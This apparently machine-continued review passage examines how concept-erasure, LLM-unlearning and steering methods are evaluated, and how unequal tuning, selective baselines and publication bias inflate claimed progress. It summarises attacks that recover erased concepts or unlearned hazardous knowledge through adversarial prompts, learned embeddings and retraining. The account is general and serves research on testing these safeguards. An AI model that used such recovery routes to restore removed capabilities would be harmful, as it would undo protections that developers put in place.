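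Some of the agents' tests never ran, and the formula counts those as finding no failure. Only 73 per cent ran on MACE, compared with all of them on UCE. Among the tests that ran, the failure rate was about 47 per cent for MACE and 57 per cent for UCE, a much smaller gap. The agents' lead over other testing tools is also smaller than Xue and colleagues report. The agents' images showed the target 51.1 per cent of the time on average. The paper gives 45.9 per cent for Ring-A-Bell, the next best tool, but its ten published results average 48.9, which cuts the lead from 5.2 points to 2.2.

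Few of these studies check whether a recovery test predicts failures in normal use. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) does. It measures the "barrier", or how hard one must push the generation process to reach the target. Zhu counted failures in 1,500 new images per model, using detectors that were not used to measure the barrier. Across 18 combinations of method and concept, a higher barrier went with fewer failures (rank correlation −0.76). Nudity appeared in 16.4 per cent of images with UCE, 9.8 per cent with ESD and 1.4 per cent with RECE, the order that the barrier predicted.

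### Which claims of progress survive

Later methods do resist recovery better, but mostly against the kind of attack their designers had in mind. In tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, adversarial prompts succeeded 26.8 per cent of the time against UCE and 7.2 per cent against RECE, which builds on UCE. With learned embeddings, the rates were 71.2 and 58.2 per cent. RECE therefore improves on UCE, but by less than a test with prompts alone would suggest. Receler also loses its lead when an attack starts from an image.

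STEREO's lead is harder to assess. It is far more resistant than ESD or UCE, but gradient ascent did better than STEREO against learned embeddings and in the completion test, and damaged unrelated concepts about as much. STEREO did slightly better against adversarial prompts. A paper that compared STEREO only with ESD and UCE would make the advance look much larger than one that also included gradient ascent.

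The ranking of ESD and UCE changes from test to test. They were almost level against learned embeddings in the experiments by Pham and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues, while ESD did better in those by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues. UCE held up much better after retraining on unrelated pictures. These tests probably measure several kinds of resistance, and a method can have one without the others. Such large reversals would be surprising if every test measured a single quality called "removal".

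### When blocking prompts is enough

Designers of erasure methods can reply that they never claimed their methods would withstand every recovery test. The right test depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker can see and change. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) defines one for models whose weights are public. It assumes that the attacker can write any prompt, but it excludes retraining because retraining could bring back even a concept that developers had filtered out of the training data. Pham and colleagues excluded retraining for a similar reason.

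The reply is strongest for a company that keeps its weights private and accepts only text. Its users cannot insert embeddings or adjust internal activity, so it matters little whether the model could still draw the target if someone did. The relevant tests use ordinary and adversarial prompts. If the service also lets users upload pictures for editing, tests that start from a picture matter too, and Receler's 15 per cent on prompts is little evidence of how it would perform on those.

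*Erased but Recoverable* concedes that neither SHACE nor other methods that edit a model's weights offer a general guarantee against someone who deliberately retrains on the target itself. But fine-tuning on a dog or on other celebrities can also bring an erased concept back by accident. Developers who release a model's weights for others to adapt therefore need to test the model after ordinary retraining.

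The reply also does not justify broader claims, such as the ESD paper's claim, quoted by Pham and colleagues, to "permanently remove" concepts from the weights. That claim is about what the model contains. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and output suppression as interchangeable can mislead people about what these methods do for legal compliance. A service may need only a method that blocks prompts well, but the method's success is not evidence that the model has lost the concept.

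Defences also have to fit the threat model. Weng and colleagues propose an extra module that disrupts the target concept during image generation. In their hardest test, it cut ESD's reproduction rate from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent. But that test assumes the attacker has the edited weights, and such an attacker could leave the module out.

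## Do language-model unlearning and steering research show the same pattern?

Research on unlearning in language models has much the same problem as research on concept erasure. Papers test similar methods in different ways, and a model can pass a test while still holding the knowledge it was meant to lose. Researchers have also disputed whether a comparison was fair in work on steering, which changes what a language model writes by altering its internal activity. In both fields, researchers have built shared tools that sometimes let them work out why two results disagree.

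### What the unlearning tests ask

Three benchmarks recur in this research.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | How the model came to know it | How researchers measure forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 1, 5 or 10 per cent of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each | Extra training before the test | Probability and wording of the model's answers |
| MUSE | News articles or books | Extra training before the test | Verbatim recall, answers to questions, signs that the text was in the training data |
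| WMDP | Expert knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks | Its ordinary training | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |

All three also check that the model keeps other knowledge. WMDP uses MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. One advantage of TOFU over WMDP is that its subjects are fictional authors, so researchers can train a second copy of the model without the material to be forgotten and see how a model that never knew it behaves. For WMDP, they would have to repeat the model's original training without the hazardous texts, which costs far too much.

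### How the methods differ

Most unlearning methods train the model on a sum of two losses, one for forgetting the target material and one for keeping everything else. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) describes twelve methods this way and sorts them into three families.

The first family makes the target text less likely. Gradient ascent minimises the logarithm of the text's probability, which has no lower limit, so training can go on until it ruins the model. GradDiff adds ordinary training on other text to limit the damage. NPO uses a loss that levels off, which simplifies to

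(2/β) · log(1 + *r*^β)

where *r* is the changed model's probability for the text divided by the original model's, and β controls how quickly the pressure fades. SimNPO keeps this formula but drops the original model, so that *r* becomes the changed model's average probability per token (a word or part of a word).

The second family disrupts the model's internal activity on the target text. RMU pushes that activity towards a random direction, while RR pushes it away from the original model's activity. The third family trains the model to refuse or to say that it does not know. As in concept erasure, many new methods make only small changes to earlier ones. SimNPO and RR each alter one part of an earlier loss, and other methods add an existing technique for robust training to NPO or RMU.

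The original papers rarely used the same tests. According to Fan and colleagues' summary, the NPO paper measured forgetting on TOFU, the RMU paper on WMDP and the RR paper on the Circuit Breakers benchmark, so readers could not rank the three methods. Seven of the twelve methods had a WMDP result for forgetting, all from multiple-choice questions alone. Implementations of the same method could also differ. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) points out that TOFU's code and MUSE's code contained different versions of NPO.

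### The 2024 critique

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that unlearning benchmarks were weak measures of progress and could mislead. They found that 82 per cent of 72 papers from that year evaluated methods using separate sets of questions about material to forget and material to keep, although real questions often involve both.

To test this, the researchers joined a question from the TOFU benchmark about an author the model should have forgotten to one about an author it should remember. With a method that trains the model to refuse, the model answered neither question. With ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forbidden questions, it answered both correctly. Across the whole test, both methods led to much worse answers about the remembered authors when the questions came in pairs. Gradient ascent did worse than either method on single questions, but its results hardly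 changed on pairs.

For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each harmless MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the texts to be forgotten. The unmodified model generally did better than before, but the RMU-trained model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near chance. This is strong evidence that RMU is less selective than it appeared, because the questions required no hazardous knowledge and the change was not designed to exploit the model's weights.

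They also showed that TOFU is easy to game. A filter that blocks any exchange containing a listed author's full name scored perfectly on the two smaller tasks. On the largest, it kept every permitted answer and missed one item in 400, which gave only a surname. ECO's success on WMDP also depended on a shortcut. The evaluation software put a topic before each question, and many MMLU topics contained the word "college". Without the topic line, ECO's classifier was right only 37 per cent of the time. These examples show that a high score cannot rule out such shortcuts, but they do not show that methods like NPO rely on them.

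### A shared library and an unstable ranking

Dorna and colleagues tried to reduce the confusion by putting nine methods, 16 measures and all three benchmarks into one library. They also published more than 450 models and used 60 of them to test the measures. Half of the 60 had been trained on the TOFU material in some form, and half had not. A good measure should separate the two groups, and its results should stay stable after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory.

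They then ranked eight methods on TOFU, tuning each over 27 trials. The first four columns of scores below are theirs. The last is a plain average of the three separate scores, calculated here for comparison.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall (harmonic mean) | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the forgotten authors | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
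| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

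Of the eight methods, GradDiff ranks first on forgetting, second on the plain average and last on the harmonic mean. A paper could honestly present it as the best or the worst method, depending on which column it reported. The model in the top row, which never saw the authors, scores only 0.31 on forgetting because it can still guess plausible answers. GradDiff's 0.97 therefore means that it went too far, whereas SimNPO came very close to the ideal.

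The ranking of GradDiff's rivals is less secure. AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO all forget more than SimNPO and keep nearly all the model's usefulness, but each ranks lower because its privacy score is only 0.06. That score comes from four membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in the training data. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve measures for robustness, and these four scored lowest. Much of SimNPO's lead over NPO therefore depends on the least robust measures tested. Dorna and colleagues also say that other ranking schemes can give very different orders.

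### Multiple choice or written answers

Fan and colleagues tested their twelve methods on the biology part of WMDP, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with both multiple-choice and written answers. NPO and RMU scored almost the same on multiple choice, at 28 and 27 per cent, where guessing would give 25. When the models wrote their own answers, a second model judged that 2 per cent of NPO's and 16 per cent of RMU's were correct, compared with 70 per cent before unlearning.

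NPO seems to have removed more of the targeted knowledge, but it also did more damage. The NPO model responded to one WMDP question by repeating a meaningless string. It scored 46 per cent on MMLU, while the RMU model scored 60 per cent. Fan and colleagues describe the two families of methods as comparable in multiple-choice ability after unlearning, but the 14-point gap on MMLU does not support that. They do conclude that NPO harms general writing more, and they rate RMU the best compromise of the twelve methods.

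Quantization can reverse the ranking of two unlearning methods. On the books in MUSE, NPO scored 2.1 for remaining knowledge at full precision and RMU scored 24.4, where lower is better. When the weights were stored in four bits, NPO's score rose to 30.3 and RMU's fell to 8.2. But RMU's score for knowledge it should have kept also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so it had not become a better unlearning method. On WMDP, quantization barely changed either method's multiple-choice scores.

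Even the order of the answer options can affect an unlearning score. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that GradDiff's score rose from 76 to 100 when the correct answers moved from mostly position A to position D. The unlearned model tended to choose A whatever the question, so the same model appeared to have unlearned more under the new order.

### Recovery and damage inside the model

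*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) classifies forgetting by whether it can be reversed and whether it harms other knowledge. In one experiment, a version of gradient ascent cut accuracy on the material to be forgotten from 78.9 to 66.2 per cent. A single pass of retraining on that material brought accuracy back to about 77 per cent. Most of the forgetting in the study was either reversible or came with lasting damage to other knowledge, although one case looked both permanent and targeted.

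As with erased images, retraining a language model on forgotten material can teach it that material again. Xu and colleagues found that retraining on other texts also restored the knowledge, but more slowly. Dorna and colleagues use a better control, a model never trained on TOFU's fictitious authors, which they retrain in the same way. Many unlearned models learned the material faster than the control, which suggests that they had kept part of it.

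In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) look at where an update changes the model. To estimate how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, they average the squared gradient of its loss over a set of texts. They then measure how far these sensitivities shift on texts about the target, on related texts and on general texts. If all three shifts are below 1.5 per cent, they call the method a "no-op". They call it "globally destructive" if the shift on general texts is at least three quarters of the larger of the other two shifts. Otherwise, it is "partially localized" if the shift is larger on target texts than on related ones, and "collateral dominant" if it is not.

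They applied this to twelve methods, four models and all three benchmarks. The table shows one method from each class on WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy losses are relative to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

| Method | Class | Shift: target | Shift: related | Shift: general | Accuracy lost: target | Accuracy lost: related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | No-op | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
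| RMU | Partially localized | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| DPO | Collateral dominant | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| GradDiff | Globally destructive | 2.81% | 4.69% | 11.40% | 55.1% | 59.0% |

At the extremes, GradDiff destroyed related knowledge along with the target, while three of the twelve methods did almost nothing. Those three may have been run with settings that were too weak, as some competing methods in concept erasure papers may have been.

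The distinction between the middle classes is much less convincing. RMU was the only method classed as partially localized on this model, but its two shifts differed by 1.01 points, less than the margin of error on the related texts alone (1.19). RMU also lost more related knowledge than DPO. Across all twelve methods, selectivity inside the model was almost uncorrelated with selectivity in its answers (−0.13). Ataee and Triantafillou therefore present their classes as a reason for further testing, not as a prediction of damage. A method's class also changes with the model and benchmark. RMU was classed as a no-op on Qwen3-32B and as collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B.

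In a retraining test, models unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the target, while models unlearned with globally destructive methods regained about one point at most. Judging safety by recovery alone would therefore rank the models damaged by those destructive methods as the safest.

### How steering works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Steering adds a vector *w* to these activations *h* at a chosen layer:

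*h* → *h* + α*w*

where α sets the strength. DiffMean, one of the simplest ways to find *w*, takes the average activations on texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average on texts that do not. It therefore needs labelled examples of every concept.

A sparse autoencoder finds many candidate vectors at once, without labelled examples. It converts activations *x* into a much longer list of features *z*, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

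*z* = σ(*x*W_enc + *b*_enc), *x̂* = *z*W_dec + *b*_dec

The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises the number of active features. Each row of W_dec is one feature's direction and can serve as a steering vector. The features have no names, so researchers usually have a language model read the texts that activate a feature and write a label for it. If the label is wrong, anyone who relies on it will steer towards a concept they didn't intend.

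### AxBench

Sparse autoencoders attracted great interest as a way to understand and control models. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared them with other methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2, using 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. One task was to detect a concept in a text. The other was to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions.

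A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Each concept had ten instructions, five to choose the steering strength and five to compute the final score.

| Method | Detection (maximum 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
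| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a vector from examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

For steering, asking the model to mention the concept worked more than five times as well as using a sparse autoencoder. DiffMean also beat the sparse autoencoder, but by a much smaller margin. Sparse autoencoders did better than four other steering methods, even though most of the competing methods had the advantage of training on labelled examples of each concept. Wu and colleagues tried to correct for this advantage by using the same examples to choose the best sparse autoencoder feature. This made sparse autoencoders as good as word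 counting at detecting concepts, but did not improve steering. The researchers also acknowledged that poor feature labels partly explained the sparse autoencoders' weak results.

ReFT-r1, the best of the steering vectors, was the AxBench paper's own method, so the benchmark's designers had a motive to favour it. The paper's text also reports that ReFT-r1 had an 88.0 per cent win rate against sparse autoencoders, but the results in the accompanying table average 81.8 per cent. Neither problem affects prompting's lead.

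### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) reported in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders could outperform simple baselines after all. They used AxBench's scoring and the larger Gemma-2 model but changed several other experimental choices.

| Choice | AxBench | Reply | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature labels | Written by a language model and published on the website Neuronpedia | Tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | Large |
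| Features and concepts | 500 sampled from Neuronpedia's list | The feature–tag pairs that matched best | Large |
| Sparsity | Less sparse autoencoders | About ten active features per token | Small |
| Intervention | Add the feature's vector | Hold the feature at a fixed value | Probably small |
| Layers | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 | Probably small |
| Choice of strength | 14 values, 10 instructions | 20 values, 20 instructions | Probably small |

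The evidence for the last column comes mainly from two checks. Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 randomly sampled features with their Neuronpedia labels and got scores largely similar to AxBench's, so the new layers and steering procedure are unlikely to explain the improvement. They also varied the sparsity directly and found little effect. But the features their matching procedure selected steered better than random ones, even with the old Neuronpedia labels.

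Jørgensen and Hansen name another difference that does not seem to exist. They write that AxBench used a single steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept.

The reply's title overstates its results. With tags from several of the sites, sparse autoencoders scored about as well as LoRA but still below prompting. The LoRA score was also copied from AxBench, where LoRA had to steer towards different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, so the tags were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The concept erasure papers that combine new results with copied ones have the same problem. A fair comparison would run LoRA, DiffMean and prompting on the same tags.

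The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Both find that prompting works best and that features sampled from Neuronpedia's list steer poorly. In AxBench, researchers took a concept from that list and relied on its label, but the reply shows that some features steer well if one first searches for good matches. This undermines the general conclusion that sparse autoencoders steer poorly, at least for Gemma-2. Jørgensen and Hansen could not get good results on Llama-3.1-8B.

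*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports results similar to AxBench's on a different task. The benchmark tests whether a method can find the part of a model's activations that represents a particular variable in a calculation. A method that learns from labelled data did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's raw activations. This does not settle whether those features are useful for steering, since a feature could be useful for steering without matching any variable in the test.

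### Comparison with concept erasure

All three fields have trouble measuring what a change leaves intact. Tests with everyday captions did not reveal Receler's damage to the styles of similar artists, and ordinary MMLU questions did not reveal RMU's sensitivity to a single term. In all three fields, a broken model can also score well on some tests. For example, NPO's meaningless string contains no hazardous knowledge, and an image of pure noise contains no nudity.

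Unlearning researchers have a firmer basis for comparison than concept erasure researchers, thanks partly to TOFU. They can compare each method's results with both the original model and one that never learned the material, so a method that does nothing gets an overall score of zero in OpenUnlearning. In one major concept erasure benchmark, by contrast, the unmodified model would have ranked second. No concept erasure benchmark discussed so far includes a model that never saw the target, because retraining Stable Diffusion without, for example, Van Gogh's work is expensive.

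The results also agree somewhat better across tests. OpenUnlearning, Fan and colleagues' study and TRIAGE together cover 22 methods, and five appear in all three if the versions of DPO count as one. RMU ranks at or near the top in all three, whereas ESD, UCE and MACE ranked in every possible order. This agreement covers only the tests these studies ran, and RMU did badly when Thaker and colleagues changed one wrong answer.

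Shared tools have made disagreements easier to trace. Because AxBench's scoring and data were public, Jørgensen and Hansen could reproduce the low scores and then show that the choice of features mattered. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) also reuses earlier work, applying Dorna and colleagues' tests to 13 measures for models that handle both images and text.

But a shared scoring rule does not make results comparable if the tasks differ. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses AxBench's scoring on six targets of its own and reports the best score on five. One of those scores is 1.399, well above the 0.894 that prompting averaged in AxBench, but the difference may come entirely from the targets. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) lists five steering benchmarks, including AxBench, and finds that each covers only part of what matters.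 The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (July 2026) likewise reports that unlearning studies remain hard to compare because they have no common standard.

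## How can every paper report an improvement while the field improves little?

Inconsistent tests make results hard to combine, but they don't explain why the new method nearly always wins. If the tests differed only by accident, the differences would favour older methods about as often as new ones. Three common practices favour the new method, and none requires dishonesty: researchers tune it more carefully than the baselines, choose which baselines to include, and publish mainly the comparisons it wins.

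### Unequal tuning

Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score varies with standard deviation *s* across combinations of settings and random seed. If researchers try five combinations for their own method, report the best and run the other method once, their method will lead by 1.16*s* on average.

| Versions of the new method | Versions of the rival | Average lead | Chance that the new method wins |
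|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.16*s* | 83% |
| 20 | 1 | 1.87*s* | 95% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.70*s* | 80% |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 50% |

The leads are calculated assuming that scores are independent and normally distributed, that no version is truly better than another, and that researchers pick the winner on the same test they report. The chances of winning don't depend on the normal distribution, because they equal the new method's share of all the versions, such as 5 out of 6.

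Some settings really are better than others, so part of the gain from tuning would remain on a fresh test. But that gain wouldn't show that the new method is better than the baseline, which might have improved as much with the same tuning.

For concept erasure, one can estimate the part of *s* that comes from testing a limited number of images. If the target appears in about 10 per cent of 200 independent images, that part is about 2.1 percentage points. The best of five equally good versions would then lead by 2.5 points, and the best of 20 by 4.0. With 1,000 images, these leads would shrink to 1.1 and 1.8 points.

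Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure a related effect. Standard textbook advice is to choose settings on separate validation data, because choosing them on the test data inflates the score. The team compared eight models on each of five image and text tasks, trying 30 random settings per model in every run. When they tuned one model on the test data and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 models moved up the ranking. When they tuned all the models on the test data, only two did. Unequal tuning therefore distorted the rankings more than tuning every model on the test data. The experiment doesn't cover the cruder inequality in the table, where the rival gets a single try.

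Small advantages of this kind can add up to a long record of apparent progress. Suppose ten teams publish in turn and their methods are all equally good. Each team tries five versions of its own method, reports the best score, and runs the previous team's method once. On average, each paper will report a gain of 1.16*s*, and the ten gains will add up to 11.6*s*. Nothing has improved, because each method's score falls back to the average when the next team reruns it.

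If each team instead had to beat the best score published so far on the same test, only about three of the ten would set a record, counting the first (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9).

In at least one field, papers that rerun existing methods often report lower scores than those already published. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 67.1 per cent of the papers it analysed contain at least one result well below a value already published for the same method. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, describe a similar case in which another team re-examined seven papers claiming that reinforcement learning had improved language models' reasoning. The team failed to find the improvements, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the original models than earlier work had.

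### Choosing the rivals and the tests

Now suppose that every score is exact, and that 5 of 14 existing methods are better than a new one. If researchers draw three rivals at random, the chance of missing all five is

(9/14) × (8/13) × (7/12) = 84/364 ≈ 23%

Almost a quarter of such papers could truthfully report that the new method beat every rival they tested. The chance is 64 per cent with one rival and 3 per cent with six. Researchers who already know the scores can guarantee this result by choosing only rivals that their method beats.

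The calculation assumes that each existing method is equally likely to be chosen. In practice, papers tend to include the same well-known older methods, as concept erasure papers do with ESD and UCE. If two of the three places always go to methods weaker than the new one, only one place is left for a stronger one, and the chance of missing all five stronger methods rises to 7/12, or 58 per cent.

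Choosing which datasets to test on can also make a method look like an improvement. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets and examined every small selection of those datasets. With the right four datasets, 46 per cent of the methods could be presented as the best and 77 per cent as among the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 per cent. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) showed the same problem using a deliberately silly method, which threw away the first quarter of every time series before comparing them. It beat the baseline on all 20 datasets the researchers chose to report.

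These experiments show what selection could do, but not how often it happens. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) looked for signs of it in 28 studies of feature selection, which means choosing which columns of a dataset a model should use. Their "win rate" is the share of datasets on which a study's new methods beat every rival.

| Period | Average datasets | Average rivals | Average win rate |
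|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 3.4 | 2.6 | 100% |
| 2010s | 6.9 | 2.9 | 75.7% |
| 2020s | 11.0 | 7.7 | 68.5% |

The number of datasets, rivals and new methods together explained 33 per cent of the variation in win rates. Beating eight rivals is always harder than beating three, so a falling win rate doesn't prove that earlier researchers chose easy opponents. The high recent win rate is more informative. A method no better than its eight rivals would beat them all on about one dataset in nine, yet new methods did so on more than two thirds. Either the new methods were usually much better or the comparisons favoured them, and we can't tell which from the win rates. Ebiele and colleagues also counted a win if any of a study's new methods won, and used the most favourable configuration when a study reported several, and both choices raise the rate.

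Only six of the 28 studies reported results for using every column, without feature selection. In three of those six, the new methods beat all their rivals on more datasets than they beat this simplest alternative. By Ebiele and colleagues' own figures, the new methods in the six studies beat the full set of columns on an average of 74 per cent of datasets, which contradicts their conclusion that most new methods can't outperform it.

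### Publishing the wins

Even fair experiments can produce a misleading literature. Suppose many teams each invent a method exactly as good as the existing one, run both once and publish only if the new one scores higher. Half will publish, and the average lead in their papers will be 1.13*s*, about as much as a team gains by picking the best of five versions. This again assumes independent, normally distributed scores.

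Selection also exaggerates real gains. If the new methods were truly better by 0.7*s*, published papers would report an average lead of 1.4*s*. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) notes more generally that publishing only statistically significant results biases reported effects upwards, even when every study is sound.

Unpublished failures are hard to count, but psychology offers a useful comparison. In a registered report, a journal guarantees publication whatever the outcome. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a study in which 96 per cent of standard psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44 per cent of registered reports. The gap is very large, although some of it may come from differences in the hypotheses researchers choose to register.

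In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for similar evidence in research that uses neural networks to solve differential equations, which describe how fluids and other physical systems change. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones.

McGreivy and Hakim also compared two groups of papers. In the first, every paper claimed that its method was faster than standard solvers or needed less computation, and 80 per cent said so in the abstract. Papers in the second group used a type of network known to be slower than standard solvers, and only 8 per cent of their abstracts reported relative speed. The contrast probably overstates the bias, because papers entered the first group only if they compared speed, while the second group was a random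 sample of papers using that type of network. But only 12 per cent of the second group compared speed anywhere, so a reader would rarely learn from these papers that the methods were slower.

### What audits of pruning found

Pruning removes weights from a neural network to make it smaller or faster. The network is usually then trained further to recover lost accuracy. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, collected results from 81 papers and could not tell which methods were best. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no earlier pruning method, and another quarter with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers.

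The audit also found unintentional novelty inflation. Researchers had largely ignored work from before 2010, and several had reinvented methods from the late 1980s and 1990s, including the basic idea of removing the smallest weights.

Blalock and colleagues built an open-source library, ShrinkBench, to prune, retrain and measure networks with the same code. They used it to prune more than 800 networks with five simple methods, including random removal. The methods' rankings depended on the network and the measure of efficiency. Choosing weights across the whole network gave better accuracy for a given model size, while choosing them layer by layer gave better accuracy for a given theoretical speed. In one unstable case, changing only the random seed moved accuracy from 88 to 61 per cent. The five methods were simplified versions of published ones, so these experiments show how fragile the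 comparisons are, but not which published method is best.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* that a fair comparison should credit a pruning method only for gains from the pruning step, not for gains from a better starting model or better retraining. The loosest comparison they describe requires the same dataset, network and degree of compression. Stricter ones add the same starting model, then the same length of retraining, and then the same learning-rate schedule, which controls how large each training update is. Most papers went no further than using the same starting model.

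To show why this matters, they retrained a basic 2017 method for longer and with a higher learning rate. It reached 75.24 per cent accuracy on a standard image test while making the network 2.31 times faster. Of the ten later results they listed beside it, seven had lower accuracy and none had a higher speed-up.

This comparison isn't entirely fair either, since some of those later methods had much less retraining and might also have improved with more. The fairest comparison is between the 2017 method and two from 2021 that had the same speed-up and retraining schedule. After four years of work, one scored about a tenth of a percentage point lower than the 2017 method (75.16 per cent) and the other about a tenth higher (75.36 per cent).

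Researchers can also disagree about what makes a comparison fair. Wang and colleagues compared a heavily pruned network with a small network of the same shape trained from scratch. The pruned network scored 79.6 per cent and the small one 76.7 when both had the same number of passes through the data. When they had the same amount of computation, the pruned network scored 75.8 per cent and lost its advantage.

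Blalock and colleagues concluded that pruning clearly works and that many methods beat random removal. But it was impossible to tell from the literature how much the newer methods had improved on earlier ones.

### What audits of speed claims found

Standard solvers for differential equations can trade accuracy for speed, which makes it easy to choose a weak baseline by accident. McGreivy and Hakim therefore require researchers to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and to use a standard solver that is efficient for the problem. Without the first requirement, running the same solver at a lower resolution could make it look like a much faster method.

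In a review of 82 papers that compared a neural network's speed with a standard solver's, 76 claimed the network was better. Sixty of those broke at least one rule for fair comparison. Papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard solver did better in seven, and in one of these a claimed 24-fold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown. The neural network still did better in the other three, but by less, with one speed-up falling from a thousandfold to sevenfold. They had focused on highly cited papers about simple problems, so one can't assume that 70 per cent of claims across the field would reverse.

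In *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, Yang and Wang (2026) traced one such claim step by step. Topology optimization means choosing where to put material in a structure, for instance to make a bracket as stiff as possible for its weight. OAT, a diffusion model, generates designs directly, while a conventional program improves a design over many rounds.

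| Comparison with the conventional program | OAT's speed-up |
|---|---|
| Times implied by the OAT paper | 134× |
| Both released programs on the same computer | 78.6× |
| An efficient version of the same conventional algorithm | 18.6× |
| The efficient version, stopped once its design is as good as OAT's | 3.47× |

OAT is the same in all four rows. The final figure comes from only five test problems, and the conventional program matched OAT's quality on three of them within the 150-round limit. The figure also favours the conventional program, because Yang and Wang worked out the right stopping point after the runs, and a user would not know it in advance.

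Yang and Wang found that the second method they studied closely was slower than the efficient conventional program on all six problems once they required equal quality. Of six other methods, two kept their advantage, one kept a much smaller advantage, one lost it, and two could not be compared fairly. One of the two that kept their advantage was still about 16,000 times faster than the conventional program used in its own paper. Yang and Wang caution that they never replaced the conventional algorithm itself, so a more efficient one might close the gap.

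Yang and Wang also audited 28 published speed claims. In their own review, they counted 11 that lacked evidence of equal design quality, while language models counted eight. These figures can't be compared with the 60 out of 76 for differential equations, because that count also includes papers that used an inefficient solver.

The baseline can matter just as much for ordinary software. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) describes code that ran 10.6 times faster than a naive starting version but only 2.03 times faster than a reasonable one.

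Yang and Wang summarise two earlier audits with similar findings. In recommender systems, only seven of 18 neural methods could be reproduced with reasonable effort, and simple rules often beat six of those seven. In metric learning, which trains models to judge how similar two items are, years of reported gains were marginal under a corrected test.

### What a state-of-the-art claim needs

A paper usually claims the state of the art because its method has the best average score. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, argues that readers take this claim to mean more, and turns their assumptions into three tests. Oh applied them to pairs of leading models on ten public benchmarks covering language, speech, images, video, tables and forecasting.

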